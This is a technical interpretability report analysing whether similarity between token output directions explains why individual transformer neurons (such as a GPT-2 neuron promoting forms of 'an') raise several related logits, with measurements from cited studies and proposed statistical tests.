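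But a random vector is barely aligned with any token, so this doesn't show that similarity matters little in real neurons. Among 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, even the best match would have a cosine of only about 0.15. A rough calculation that treats the other tokens as independent suggests that a token with a cosine of 0.6 to that best match would rank in the top 30 about one time in five. If the write vector had a cosine of 0.3 with its top token and were otherwise random, the similar token would almost always rank in the top 30. Training can therefore produce groups just by aligning a neuron with one token, because the similarity terms then raise the logits of similar tokens.

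All of this depends on Σ being isotropic. Otherwise, the correlation between the weights on two tokens can differ from the cosine between their output directions. For example, the output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, so their cosine is 0. If the write vectors have variance 4 along the first coordinate, variance 1 along the second, and no covariance between the two, then the covariance of the weights is 4 − 1 = 3 and each weight has variance 4 + 1 = 5, so the correlation is 0.6. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6, but if the coordinate variances are instead 1 and 4, the covariance of the weights is 4 − 4 = 0, so they are uncorrelated.

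Trained weights probably aren't isotropic. Researchers often compare a weight matrix with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values (how strongly the matrix acts in different directions) to expect from a random matrix. Even isotropic random weights look uneven in a finite sample. With 5,120 neurons in 1,280 dimensions, the law gives sample variances between 0.25 and 2.25 times the true variance, depending on the direction. Values outside the expected range suggest learned structure. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that training creates such outliers, particularly in attention query matrices and in later layers, while attention output matrices stay closer to their random initialization. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the same law to find outliers in attention weights, but warns that the threshold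 is approximate because trained weights aren't random Gaussian matrices and may have heavy-tailed spectra.

Heavy tails would make the population correlation harder to interpret, because a few neurons could produce most of it. Suppose that 5,100 neurons have independent weights with variance 1 on two tokens, and 20 others have a weight of 10 on both. The correlation over all 5,120 neurons is about 0.28, even though the two weights are unrelated for more than 99% of them. Longer write vectors also contribute more to Σ, and that length is partly arbitrary, as the dispute over dot products showed.

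### Groups of tokens

Neuron 892 promotes at least three forms of "an", so comparing each one with " an" alone may miss similarities among the others. The split extends to a group of *k* reference tokens through their Gram matrix G, the table of dot products between their output directions, with entries Gₐᵦ = uₐ·uᵦ. Write *w* as a combination of the group's directions plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them:

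w = Σₐ cₐuₐ + r

The sum here runs over the *k* tokens. Taking the dot product with each direction in the group gives *k* equations, which in matrix form are s = Gc, where *s* is the list of the neuron's weights on the group and *c* the list of coefficients. As long as no direction in the group is a combination of the others, G has an inverse and c = G⁻¹s. For a token *j* outside the group, let gⱼ be the list of its dot products with the group's directions. Its weight is then

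sⱼ = gⱼᵀG⁻¹s + uⱼ·r

The first summand is the similarity term for the whole group, and with a single reference token it reduces to the earlier formula.

The inverse keeps the calculation from counting shared similarity twice. Suppose all directions have length 1, " an" and " An" have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and 0.6 each with "an", and the neuron's weights are 1 on " an" and 0.9 on " An". Adding the separate similarity terms for "an" would give 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14. The correct figure is 0.63, only slightly more than the 0.6 from " an" alone, because " an" already shares most of what " An" has in common with "an".

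The Gram matrix also shows that similarity never makes a pattern of weights impossible unless some directions in the group are combinations of others. For any list of weights *s*, the write vector with coefficients G⁻¹s and no remainder produces exactly those weights. What similarity does change is how long the write vector has to be, since the shortest one that gives the weights *s* has a squared length of sᵀG⁻¹s. For two tokens whose output directions have length 1, the minimum lengths are:

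| Cosine between the two directions | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1 and 0 | Weights 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 0.95 | 1.01 | 3.20 | 6.32 |

When two tokens have nearly orthogonal output directions, raising both logits takes about as long a vector as raising one and lowering the other. At a cosine of 0.95, raising both takes a vector barely longer than raising one and ignoring the effect on the other, while raising one and lowering the other takes a vector six times as long. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, and this favors raising similar tokens together unless separating them improves the predictions enough. This seems to me the most defensible form of the geometric explanation. It is compatible with the layer 34 neuron that Miller and Neo paired with "an", which separates "an" from " an" even if the two tokens have similar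 vectors.

A large enough group of tokens will account for any neuron's output weights. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 dimensions and far more tokens than that, and 1,280 linearly independent output directions would span the whole space and leave no remainder. The group's similarity term is therefore informative only if the group is small and chosen without looking at the neuron's weights.

### Which token the neuron is "for"

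The split requires a reference token, and the geometry doesn't determine which token to use. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if similarity to " an" can account for the boost to " An", similarity to " An" can equally account for the boost to " an". In the example with weights of 1 and 0.8 and a cosine of 0.6, using " An" as the reference gives " an" a similarity term of 0.48 and a residual term of 0.52. These terms differ from those for " An" with " an" as the reference only because the weights differ. If both weights were 1, the residual term would be 0.4 whichever token was the reference.

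Choosing the token with the largest weight doesn't solve this, because longer output directions get larger weights. Suppose the direction of " an" had length 1 and that of " An" had length 2, again with a cosine of 0.6. A neuron that wrote exactly the vector for " an" would have a weight of 1 on " an" and 1.2 on " An", so the wrong token would be chosen. Choosing the token with the highest cosine avoids this error and also makes *r* as short as possible. However, some vectors in high-dimensional spaces are near neighbours of unusually many others, an effect called hubness, and Schubert notes that hubness also affects cosine similarity. Miller and Neo suspect that it explains the odd tokens in their search. Such a token could become the reference for neurons that have little to do with it.

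The neuron may also promote neither token specifically. Suppose the directions of " an" and " An" each consist of a shared component and a separate component, with the separate components at right angles to each other and to the shared one. A neuron that writes only the shared component raises both tokens equally. If the two directions have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.6, the split still assigns 40% of the second token's weight to the residual term, though the neuron writes nothing specific to that token. A sizeable residual term therefore shows only that the neuron's output direction differs from the reference token's vector, not that the neuron promotes the second token independently.

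Any further evidence has to come from outside the output weights, such as from the contexts in which the neuron activates. If a neuron activates only in the middle of sentences, where " an" is often a likely next token and " An" almost never is, its weight on " An" has little effect on the model's predictions. Another neuron with the same write vector might also activate at the start of sentences, where the weight on " An" would matter.

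## How similar the output directions are in trained models

The similarity term depends on the cosine between two output directions, so evaluating the geometric explanation requires cosines measured in trained models. Published average cosines between pairs of tokens range from about 0.02 to above 0.3. Much of this variation arises because researchers measured different matrices and because, in some models, all token vectors share a common component.

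### The cosines that chance would produce

Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an expected cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.028 at GPT-2 Large's width of 1,280. A token's nearest neighbour has a higher expected cosine because it is the largest of about 50,000. The usual formula for the largest of *N* independent normal draws, √(2 ln N) standard deviations, is a little too high for realistic vocabularies. For 130,067 draws, the formula gives 4.85, while *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates 4.44. For 50,000 draws, the largest is about 4.24 standard deviations, so chance alone would give a token in GPT-2 Large a nearest neighbour with a cosine of about 0.12. The largest cosine among all 1.3 billion pairs of tokens would be about 0.17.

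A cosine of 0.1 is notable for two tokens chosen in advance, since it is 3.6 standard deviations from zero, but for a token and its nearest neighbour it would be lower than chance predicts.

Training can't make the output directions of a whole vocabulary much closer to orthogonal than random directions are. By the Welch bound, the average squared cosine over all pairs, counting each vector with itself, is at least 1/d, where d is the dimension of the vectors. Random directions already come very close to this minimum, so training can raise the average but barely lower it.

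### Input vectors and output directions

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues published cosines between token vectors in eight language models. For each model, they compared 4,096 sampled tokens with the rest of the vocabulary. Depending on the model, the mean cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030, and between 94.8% and 99.9% of pairs had cosines within 0.1 of zero. But a token's cosine with its nearest neighbour averaged between 0.23 and 0.49. With random vectors, that average would be 0.07 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 130,000.

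The output directions of most tokens are nearly orthogonal to each other, but each token has a few neighbours that are much closer than expected by chance. The number of neighbours varies a lot between models. In Qwen3-8B, a token had on average 0.4 neighbours with a cosine above 0.3, while in Moonlight-16B it had 12. Very close neighbours are less common. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the median cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour was 0.32, and only 1% of tokens had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.68.

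Jia and colleagues measured input embeddings, which don't directly determine any logit in Llama 3.1 or Qwen3-8B because those models have untied embeddings. If the output directions were equally similar, a neuron that wrote only along one token's direction would typically raise the nearest neighbour's logit by a quarter to a half as much as the token's own, assuming equal lengths. That would be too little to explain a neuron that raises both tokens equally.

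The input vectors are also a poor substitute for the output directions. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) compared the input and output vectors of the same token in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. The two matrices could still arrange the tokens similarly, because rotating a whole matrix leaves every cosine within it unchanged but can make each vector orthogonal to its counterpart in the other matrix. In the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.012 between counterparts, which rose to 0.440 after the rotation that best aligned the two matrices.

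Comparing nearest neighbours avoids this problem. Lopardo and colleagues measured how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours in the input matrix were also among its ten nearest in the output matrix. The overlap was 46% in OLMo-1B, 37% in Qwen3-8B and 61% in Pythia-2.8B. Using input vectors to explain a neuron's output weights would therefore mean getting about half of a token's nearest output neighbours wrong.

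### GPT-2 and its shared vector

Since GPT-2 has tied embeddings, measurements of its input matrix also apply to its output directions, apart from the gain of the final normalization. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) calculated the cosines between every pair of tokens in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, but not GPT-2 Large. The table lists these results alongside those for two of Jia and colleagues' models, with the standard deviation of cosines between random vectors of the same width.

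| Model | Vectors measured | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Standard deviation by chance | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Tied | 0.270 | 0.054 | 0.036 | Not reported |
| GPT-2 Medium | Tied | 0.309 | 0.047 | 0.031 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Input | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-8B | Input | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.232 |

Luisto notes that the cosines are close to normally distributed. If so, fewer than one token pair in 1,000 in GPT-2 Small has a cosine below 0.1, and almost no two tokens have nearly orthogonal output directions. Taken at face value, this would mean that a neuron that promotes one token must also promote nearly all the others.

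But most of this similarity comes from a single vector that all the tokens share. Jia and colleagues work out the effect for a simple case in which each token's vector, scaled to length 1, consists of a shared unit vector *c* and a unit vector *v* of its own, at a right angle to *c*:

uᵢ = √ρ c + √(1 − ρ) vᵢ

The cosine between two tokens is then

cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) = ρ + (1 − ρ) vᵢ·vⱼ

If the separate parts are orthogonal on average, ρ is the mean cosine. For GPT-2 Small that gives ρ = 0.27, so each token should have a cosine of about √0.27 = 0.52 with the shared vector.

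Subtracting the vocabulary mean from every output direction removes this shared vector without changing any prediction. If every token contained the same proportion of the shared vector, a raw cosine of 0.6 would become (0.6 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) = 0.45, and the cosine of a typical pair would fall to zero. The standard deviation of the cosines would grow to 0.074, about twice the chance value. The proportion varies between real tokens, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that GPT-2's output directions are much less similar than the raw cosines imply.

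### Tied and untied models

Guha compared the input matrices of dozens of models by their mean cosine plus two standard deviations, which he uses to separate incidental similarity from meaningful relationships between tokens. The models fall into two groups, one with values above 0.2 and the other with values of about 0.1 or less. Nearly all models in the first group have tied embeddings. The tied models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B have values of 0.25 and 0.21, while the untied Qwen3-8B has 0.06. Based on Luisto's figures, the values for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium would be 0.38 and 0.40.

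The tied models tend to be smaller, but their narrower vectors don't explain the difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B is untied and has 2,048 dimensions, fewer than Qwen3-4B's 2,560, yet its value is 0.06. Tying doesn't fully explain the difference either. Gemma 2 27B and the two larger Gemma 3 models are tied but have values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Guha reports that some untied models are in the high group.

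Guha's conclusion that the models in the high group lack nearly orthogonal embeddings is too strong for the output side. His measure includes the mean cosine, which he says is typically between 0.1 and 0.9 in this group, so a single shared vector can produce a high value even when the tokens are otherwise nearly orthogonal. Gemma 7B is the extreme case, at 0.999. If its output directions were almost identical in every respect that matters for prediction, the model could hardly distinguish one next token from another. Small differences between long, nearly parallel vectors barely change the raw cosine but can still produce large differences between logits.

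The low values of untied models may also arise because input vectors stay close to their random starting values. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 training steps, the input vectors of an untied OLMo-1B had a mean cosine of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. A nearly orthogonal input matrix is therefore weak evidence that training favours nearly orthogonal output directions.

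### Which tokens are close neighbours

Guha looked for tokens that are the nearest neighbour of many others. These often have ten or more tokens around them, mostly capitalization variants and inflections, such as "Cat" and "cats" around "cat". Related words with different spellings, such as "cat" and "dog", are less similar. He suggests that "cat" and "dog" each point partly toward a common direction for animals rather than toward each other, but calls this speculative.

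*Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared distances between token vectors in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B with human judgments about words. One set of judgments distinguishes words with similar meanings, such as "car" and "truck", from words that share a topic, such as "car" and "road". In the fully trained Pythia-12B, the distances had a correlation of 0.56 with judgments of similar meaning and 0.21 with judgments of shared topic. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50.

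This fits the task of predicting the next token, since "car" and "truck" can often fill the same gap in a sentence, while "car" and "road" usually can't. For the same reason, " though" and " however" plausibly have similar output directions, as they often fit the same position. " An" and " an" rarely do, so if their output directions are similar, it is more likely because similar words follow them, or because a model with tied input and output embeddings benefits from representing them similarly as inputs.

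The study covers only tokens that are full words, so it provides no evidence about "an" without a leading space, which is usually a word fragment. It compares vectors by the rank order of their coordinates, because a few oversized coordinates can dominate a cosine even when they have little effect on the model. When Papadimitriou and Prince repeated the tests of word meaning with cosines, the results were almost identical.

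### When the similarities appear

Papadimitriou and Prince analyzed 339 public checkpoints from throughout the two models' training. In Pythia-12B, the match with human similarity judgments came close to its final level within about 10,000 of more than 140,000 steps. The match with grammatical categories, such as parts of speech, peaked after about 15% of training and then mostly settled at a lower level. Output vectors followed much the same course as input vectors.

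But the individual vectors kept moving after that. The pairs that drew closest together after step 20,000 were mostly rare technical nouns and their inflected forms, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" or "vertex" and "vertices". Others were spelling or case variants, such as "tumours" and "tumors" or "nous" and "Nous". So variants of a rare word can become similar long after common words of similar meaning do.

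The geometric explanation takes the output directions as given and uses them to explain why a neuron raises several logits. But the write vectors and output directions change together during training. If a neuron already raises the logits of "neutrino" and "neutrinos" in the same contexts, the gradients may make the two tokens' output directions more similar, so some of the similarity could result from the neuron raising both logits. Checkpoints could show which came first for a particular neuron, but these studies tracked only the token vectors.

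### Gain, length and glitch tokens

Luisto's figures for GPT-2 leave out the gain of the final normalization, which can change cosines a lot if it is uneven. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but a gain of 2 on the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. One should therefore fold in the gain before measuring cosines. Subtracting the mean leaves the predictions unchanged only if one does it before scaling the vectors to length 1.

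Cosines also ignore the lengths of the output vectors, which affect how much a neuron changes each logit. In GPT-2 Small, these lengths typically differ only modestly, with an average of 3.96 and the middle half between 3.67 and 4.25. In OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that output vectors get longer as token frequency rises to about 10,000 occurrences in their sample, then get somewhat shorter at higher frequencies.

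Even a modest difference in vector length affects which tokens rank highest for a neuron. Suppose the write vectors are random and one token's vector is 20% longer than the others in a vocabulary of 50,000. The standard deviation of its logit weights across neurons is then also 20% larger. To rank first for a neuron, its weight must reach about 4.24 of the other tokens' standard deviations, which is only 3.53 of its own. It will rank first for more than ten times as many neurons as an average token, which is one way a token can become a hub.

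A shared vector also creates hubs, which affect cosines too. In GPT-2 Small, a token that pointed exactly along the shared vector would have an average cosine of 0.52 with the others. Unrelated tokens have an average cosine of 0.27 with each other, and if those cosines were normally distributed, the highest of 50,000 would be only about 0.50. This token would therefore be the nearest neighbour of many tokens that have no close variant. Subtracting the mean removes this kind of hub. The clusters around words like "cat" are also hubs, but they reflect real relationships between the tokens.

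The odd tokens that Miller and Neo saw near the top for many neurons are probably hubs of a less useful kind. They belong to the so-called glitch tokens, which are in the vocabulary but almost never occurred in the training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. The training loss itself suggests how such tokens could become similar to each other. At each position, gradient descent changes a token's output direction by

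Δuⱼ = η(yⱼ − pⱼ)h

Here *h* is the normalized final vector, pⱼ is the token's predicted probability, η is the learning rate, and yⱼ is 1 if token *j* comes next and 0 otherwise. A token that never comes next receives only the negative part of the update. The output directions of all such tokens therefore move away from the average final vector, and so toward each other. A neuron that writes in the direction opposite to that average would raise the logits of the whole group. Similarity between their output directions would correctly explain the shared boost, even though the tokens have only their rarity in common.

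*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists the tokens most closely associated with each attention head in GPT-2 Small. It reports that dividing each centred output vector by its length made less interpretable tokens less prominent.

### The same logits with different cosines

There is a deeper difficulty with cosines, which remains even after folding in the gain and subtracting the mean. Take any invertible matrix *A*. Replace every output direction *u* by A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of *A*, and replace the normalized final vector *h* by Ah. Every logit stays the same:

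(A⁻ᵀu)·(Ah) = uᵀA⁻¹Ah = u·h

A neuron's write vector becomes *Aw* for the same reason, so its direct logit weights also stay the same. But the cosines between output directions change unless *A* only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the vectors.

The three-token example from the start of the report shows how much can change. Let *A* be the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 1).

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
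|---|---|---|
| Output direction of " an" | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output direction of " An" | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output direction of " the" | (−1, 3) | (−7, 10) |
| Write vector | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Direct logit weights | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Final logits | 2.0, 1.8, 4.0 | 2.0, 1.8, 4.0 |
| Cosine of " an" and " An" | 0.99 | 0 |
| Cosine of " an" and " the" | 0 | −0.57 |

Similarity to " an" accounts for 2.8 of the neuron's weight of 3 on " An" in the original coordinates, and for none of it in the new coordinates. The model makes the same predictions in both coordinate systems, so we can't use its predictions to determine which split is correct.

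Part of this freedom exists in any actual transformer. Doubling one coordinate of the gain and halving that coordinate in every unembedding vector leaves the model's computation unchanged. Folding in the gain removes this ambiguity. Storing the residual stream in coordinates given by a general matrix *A* would change its length, and therefore the σ that the normalization divides by, unless the normalization were also rewritten. The trained coordinates are therefore somewhat special, but because of the normalization and the training procedure, not the logits.

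Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) make a related criticism in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each item and score items with dot products. Such models need a penalty on large weights. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, one can stretch any coordinate in one matrix and shrink it in the other without changing the scores or the penalty. The cosines between items are then arbitrary. In one case, a particular scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

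If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines have definite values, but those values depend partly on the penalty. Weight decay in language models applies to each matrix separately. The analogy is imperfect because a transformer isn't linear, but it gives a reason to doubt that a cosine of 0.6 means the same thing in two models trained with different settings.

### The causal inner product

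In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the coordinates. It uses concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. For example, "king" can be changed to "queen" or to the French "roi", and making one change doesn't prevent the other. They call an inner product causal if it makes the directions for such concepts orthogonal.

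Under an assumption about how independent concepts are distributed over the vocabulary, they derive a family of suitable inner products. The simplest member uses the inverse of *C*, the covariance matrix of the output directions over all tokens:

⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ = uᵢᵀC⁻¹uⱼ

To see why the coordinates no longer matter, apply the same change as before. The covariance matrix becomes A⁻ᵀCA⁻¹, whose inverse is AC⁻¹Aᵀ. The new inner product is then

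(uᵢᵀA⁻¹)(AC⁻¹Aᵀ)(A⁻ᵀuⱼ) = uᵢᵀC⁻¹uⱼ

Every *A* cancels in the formula. Park and colleagues apply it to differences between word vectors, where any shared vector also cancels. Comparing single tokens requires subtracting the vocabulary mean first.

The formula amounts to rescaling the space so that the output directions vary equally in every direction, then taking ordinary dot products. This gives directions in which the tokens differ little more weight relative to those in which they differ a lot. If the rescaled vectors have equal lengths, their average squared cosine is 1/d, the minimum that the Welch bound allows. The vocabulary as a whole is then no more spread out than random vectors, but individual pairs can still be close.

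In LLaMA-2-7B, Park and colleagues found that most pairs of independent concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. The ordinary dot product gave similar results in that model but worked less well in Gemma-2B. This somewhat supports using the ordinary dot product in models like LLaMA-2, though the test compared concepts, not single tokens.

The causal inner product doesn't depend on the coordinates, but other similarity measures share this property, so it isn't enough to make the causal inner product the right measure for neurons. Any matrix *M* that changes to AMAᵀ when the coordinates change gives a similarity, uᵢᵀMuⱼ, that stays the same. One such matrix is the covariance Σ of the neurons' write vectors, which gives the correlation between neurons' weights on two tokens. Another is the covariance of the final vectors *h* over many texts, which gives the correlation between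 the two tokens' logits. The causal inner product would match the measure based on Σ only if Σ were proportional to C⁻¹, which would mean that neurons write most strongly in the directions where tokens differ least. Park and colleagues' argument doesn't imply that they do.

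## Testing whether similarity explains a shared boost

The cosine between two output directions is the same for every neuron in a model, so it can't by itself explain why a particular neuron raises both tokens. We also need the neuron's weights and some expectation to compare them with. The weakest tests can show only that two tokens aren't similar enough to matter. Stronger tests can show that the tokens are similar but their similarity doesn't explain the neuron's weights. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

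### Matched controls

If neuron 892 raises " An" because the output directions of " An" and " an" are similar, then " An" should be more similar to " an" than comparable tokens are. To test this, one could take 200 tokens with about the same frequency and vector length as " An", then rank " An" among them by cosine similarity to " an". Matching on frequency matters because very rare tokens tend to have output directions similar to one another, and matching on length matters because longer vectors get larger direct logit weights. If " An" ranked in the middle, similarity to " an" couldn't explain why the neuron raises " An" but not other comparable tokens.

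A high rank is much weaker evidence, because a neuron can write separately toward two tokens that happen to be similar. Picking the tokens from the top of the neuron's list also biases the comparison slightly. For a random write vector in 1,280 dimensions, the top 30 of 50,000 random output directions have an average cosine of about 0.10 with the write vector, and therefore about 0.01 with each other. That is only a third of a standard deviation for a single pair, but about seven standard errors for the average over all 435 pairs. Comparing this average with zero would therefore show significant similarity even though the output directions are random. Repeating the whole comparison with random write vectors gives a better baseline.

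### Similar tokens that the neuron does not raise

Matched controls start from the tokens that the neuron promotes, but other tokens may be just as similar to " an" and get no boost. Whether those tokens count against the explanation depends on how much similarity is supposed to explain. Suppose a token *k* has the same length as " An" and the same cosine with " an", so that both tokens have the same similarity term. If the neuron has a large weight on " An" and none on *k*, the difference comes entirely from the residual terms, and similarity to " an" can't explain why the neuron raises " An" rather than *k*. Similarity can still contribute to the weight on " An", but then something else in the write vector must cancel the same contribution to *k*.

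Such an exception wouldn't arise by chance. In the earlier example with cosines of 0.3 and 0.6, if the remainder were random, the neuron's expected cosine with *k* would be more than eight standard deviations above zero, so training must have built the exception into the write vector. A few exceptions are unsurprising in a model that has to distinguish similar tokens. But if the neuron raised only five of the 20 tokens with cosines near 0.6, similarity would be a poor predictor of its effects, and the boost to those five would need another explanation.

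Neuron 892 may have an exception of this kind, since its weight on "an" without the space is well below its weights on " An" and "An". If "an" is also less similar to " an" than the other two are, the lower weight fits the explanation. If it is equally similar, the lower weight is evidence that similarity alone doesn't explain the boost.

### Predicting one weight from the other neurons

Real write vectors aren't random apart from one token's direction, so a better expectation comes from the other neurons in the same layer. Write sᵢ(n) and sⱼ(n) for neuron *n*'s weights on the two tokens. Leaving out the neuron in question, fit a line through the origin, whose slope is

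β = Σₙ sᵢ(n) sⱼ(n) / Σₙ sᵢ(n)²

The predicted weight on token *j* is then βsᵢ, and the neuron's actual weight exceeds it by sⱼ − βsᵢ. Dividing this excess by the typical scatter of the other neurons around the line shows whether it is unusual.

Suppose the weights on both tokens have a standard deviation of 1 across the layer, β is 0.6, and the neuron has a weight of 8 on token *i* and 7 on token *j*. The predicted weight on token *j* is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The other neurons scatter around the line with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so the excess of 2.2 is 2.75 standard deviations. That would be evidence that the neuron raises token *j* more than its weight on token *i* implies. If the weight on token *j* were 5, the excess would be only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the neuron's weight on token *j* would need no separate explanation.

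The slope, the prediction and the excess in this test don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. The regression uses only direct logit weights, and a change of coordinates leaves those the same, as in the three-token example.

The choice of baseline still matters, so one should subtract each neuron's average weight over the vocabulary before fitting the line. Dividing each neuron's weights by their standard deviation over the vocabulary also removes the effect of its write vector's partly arbitrary length, without making the result depend on the coordinates again. The arbitrary sign of a gated neuron doesn't affect the fit, because reversing the sign of both weights leaves their product unchanged.

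Extreme neurons are a bigger problem. A weight of 8 standard deviations lies far outside the range of most neurons, so the prediction is reliable only if the relationship stays linear that far out. A few other extreme neurons can also largely determine the slope. Refitting the line without them shows how much the slope depends on them.

Even a perfect fit doesn't establish that geometry is responsible, because the slope β reflects whatever makes neurons in this layer raise the two tokens together. Similarity alone implies a slope of (|uⱼ|/|uᵢ|) cos θ. If β is 0.6 but the output directions are nearly orthogonal, a neuron on the line is typical of its layer, but similarity explains neither its shared boost nor that of the other neurons. This comparison depends on the choice of coordinates and the regression doesn't, so we can test whether a neuron is unusual for its layer without choosing coordinates,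 but we have to choose them to test whether similarity explains the layer's typical pattern.

### Correcting for the search

An excess of 2.75 standard deviations is fairly strong evidence if one chose token *j* before looking at the neuron, but no evidence if one chose it because its excess was large. Among 50,000 independent, normally distributed effects, about 150 exceed 2.75 standard deviations by chance, and the largest is typically near 4.2. The threshold has to be about 4.75 to keep the chance of any false alarm across the whole vocabulary at 5%.

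One commenter on the post *do we need sparsity afterall* discussed a method that ranks neurons by a gradient-based score and finds a small set with a large influence on predictions. The commenter noted that the top of such a ranking would contain large effects even if the neurons were random.

The size of the correction depends on how the tokens were chosen. The forms " An", "An" and "an" are obvious candidates for any neuron that promotes " an", so one could list all three in advance and use a threshold of about 2.1 standard deviations. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* also mentions " Ancients", but that token came from reading the neuron's list, so it would need to pass 4.75. Extending the search to all 184,320 neurons of GPT-2 Large gives 9.3 billion neuron–token pairs, and chance alone would produce a largest effect of about 6.4 standard deviations. These thresholds assume normal distributions.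 Trained weights may have heavier tails, so it is safer to run the same search on suitable random vectors and use the largest result as the threshold.

Neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct illustrate the difference between a weight that is merely the largest found by searching the vocabulary and a real alignment. For 15 of the first 20 neurons in layer 13, the largest direct logit weight is between 0.057 and 0.107 in absolute value, and the top tokens are mostly unrelated. One of the other five has a weight of 0.312 on one form of "coming", 0.268, 0.246 and 0.228 on three more forms, and 0.224 on "Up". These weights leave out the gain of the final normalization, and because they are absolute values, they don't show which tokens the neuron raises and which it lowers. Still, they are far larger than the weights that searching a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens finds for most neurons.

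### Removing a token's direction from the write vector

A natural experiment is to remove the part of the write vector that points toward " an" and see whether the boost to " An" disappears. This is directional ablation, and it replaces *w* with

w′ = w − (sᵢ/|uᵢ|²) uᵢ

The direct effect can be calculated without an experiment, because the weight that remains on token *j* is the residual term from the earlier split. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.8 and a cosine of 0.6, the weight on " An" would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Running the model with everything else frozen should give the same three-quarters drop in the boost to " An", so it would only test whether the code works.

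The ablation also inherits the cosine's dependence on coordinates. One can avoid this by subtracting a different vector:

w′ = w − (sᵢ/uᵢᵀΣuᵢ) Σuᵢ

Here Σ is again the average of w wᵀ over the layer's other neurons, so Σuᵢ is the average of their write vectors, each multiplied by its weight on token *i*. This version removes what neurons that promote " an" typically write, not just the vector for " an". The remaining weight on token *j* is sⱼ − βsᵢ, which equals the excess from the regression. Avrahamy and colleagues use repeated subtractions to separate several groups of tokens in one neuron.

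Running the whole model adds information because later layers process the altered stream and the final normalization recomputes σ. The experiment needs a control, since any change to the stream might move the logit of " An". Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length shows how large a change to expect when the subtracted direction is unrelated to " an".

### Setting the activation by hand

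Researchers more often change a neuron's activation than its write vector. But the activation scales the similarity term and the residual term equally, so changing it can't separate their contributions. Such an experiment can refute the claim that a neuron raises both tokens in the running model, but it can't show why the neuron does so.

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, multiplied neuron weights in Llama 3.1 8B by the unembedding matrix to find neurons to manipulate, which took under 10 seconds for all 458,752 neurons. He converted each neuron's result into token probabilities and looked for neurons that gave one token an unusually high probability compared with their other top tokens. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 did this for "dog", and its other top tokens included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. Neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer, did this for "California", and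 its top tokens also included ones for Sacramento and LA.

He then clamped each neuron, fixing its output at values from −500 to 500. After "My favourite animal is", the probability of "dog" went from zero at strongly negative values to over 0.9 at strongly positive ones. After "I live in", the probability of "California" rose to nearly 1 at strongly negative values instead. Davies calls this curious and attributes the steepness of the curve to the neuron's place in the last layer, but doesn't explain why negative values raise the probability.

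The sign is less puzzling given which weights he decoded. They come from the up-projection, the linear input vector of a gated neuron, so they describe what the neuron reads, not what it writes. A neuron can respond to a direction associated with "California" and still have a write vector with a negative weight on that token. Subtracting the write vector would then raise the logit. Or he may have applied the clamp before the multiplication by the gate, and the gate was negative. The direct logit weight on "California" would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give it.

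The size of the clamp also limits what the experiment can show. As the activation *a* grows, the neuron's contribution comes to dominate the final stream, and σ grows with it. For a last-layer neuron with RMSNorm in a *d*-dimensional stream, each logit approaches a limit:

zᵢ → √d (uᵢ·w)/|w|

For a large negative activation, the limit has the opposite sign. The ranking of the tokens no longer depends on the text, only on their direct logit weights. Davies doesn't say how large these activations normally are, and he calls the value of 145 he used in a later test "arbitrarily high". In that test, when asked about its favourite animal, the chat version of the model talked about dogs in all five sample answers, while the unaltered model also mentioned cats, elephants and sloths.

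Davies measured only one token's probability in each sweep, so we can't tell whether "puppy" rose with "dog". This is the more serious gap for studying a shared boost. A useful version of the experiment would keep the activation within its normal range and record the logits of both tokens and their matched controls.

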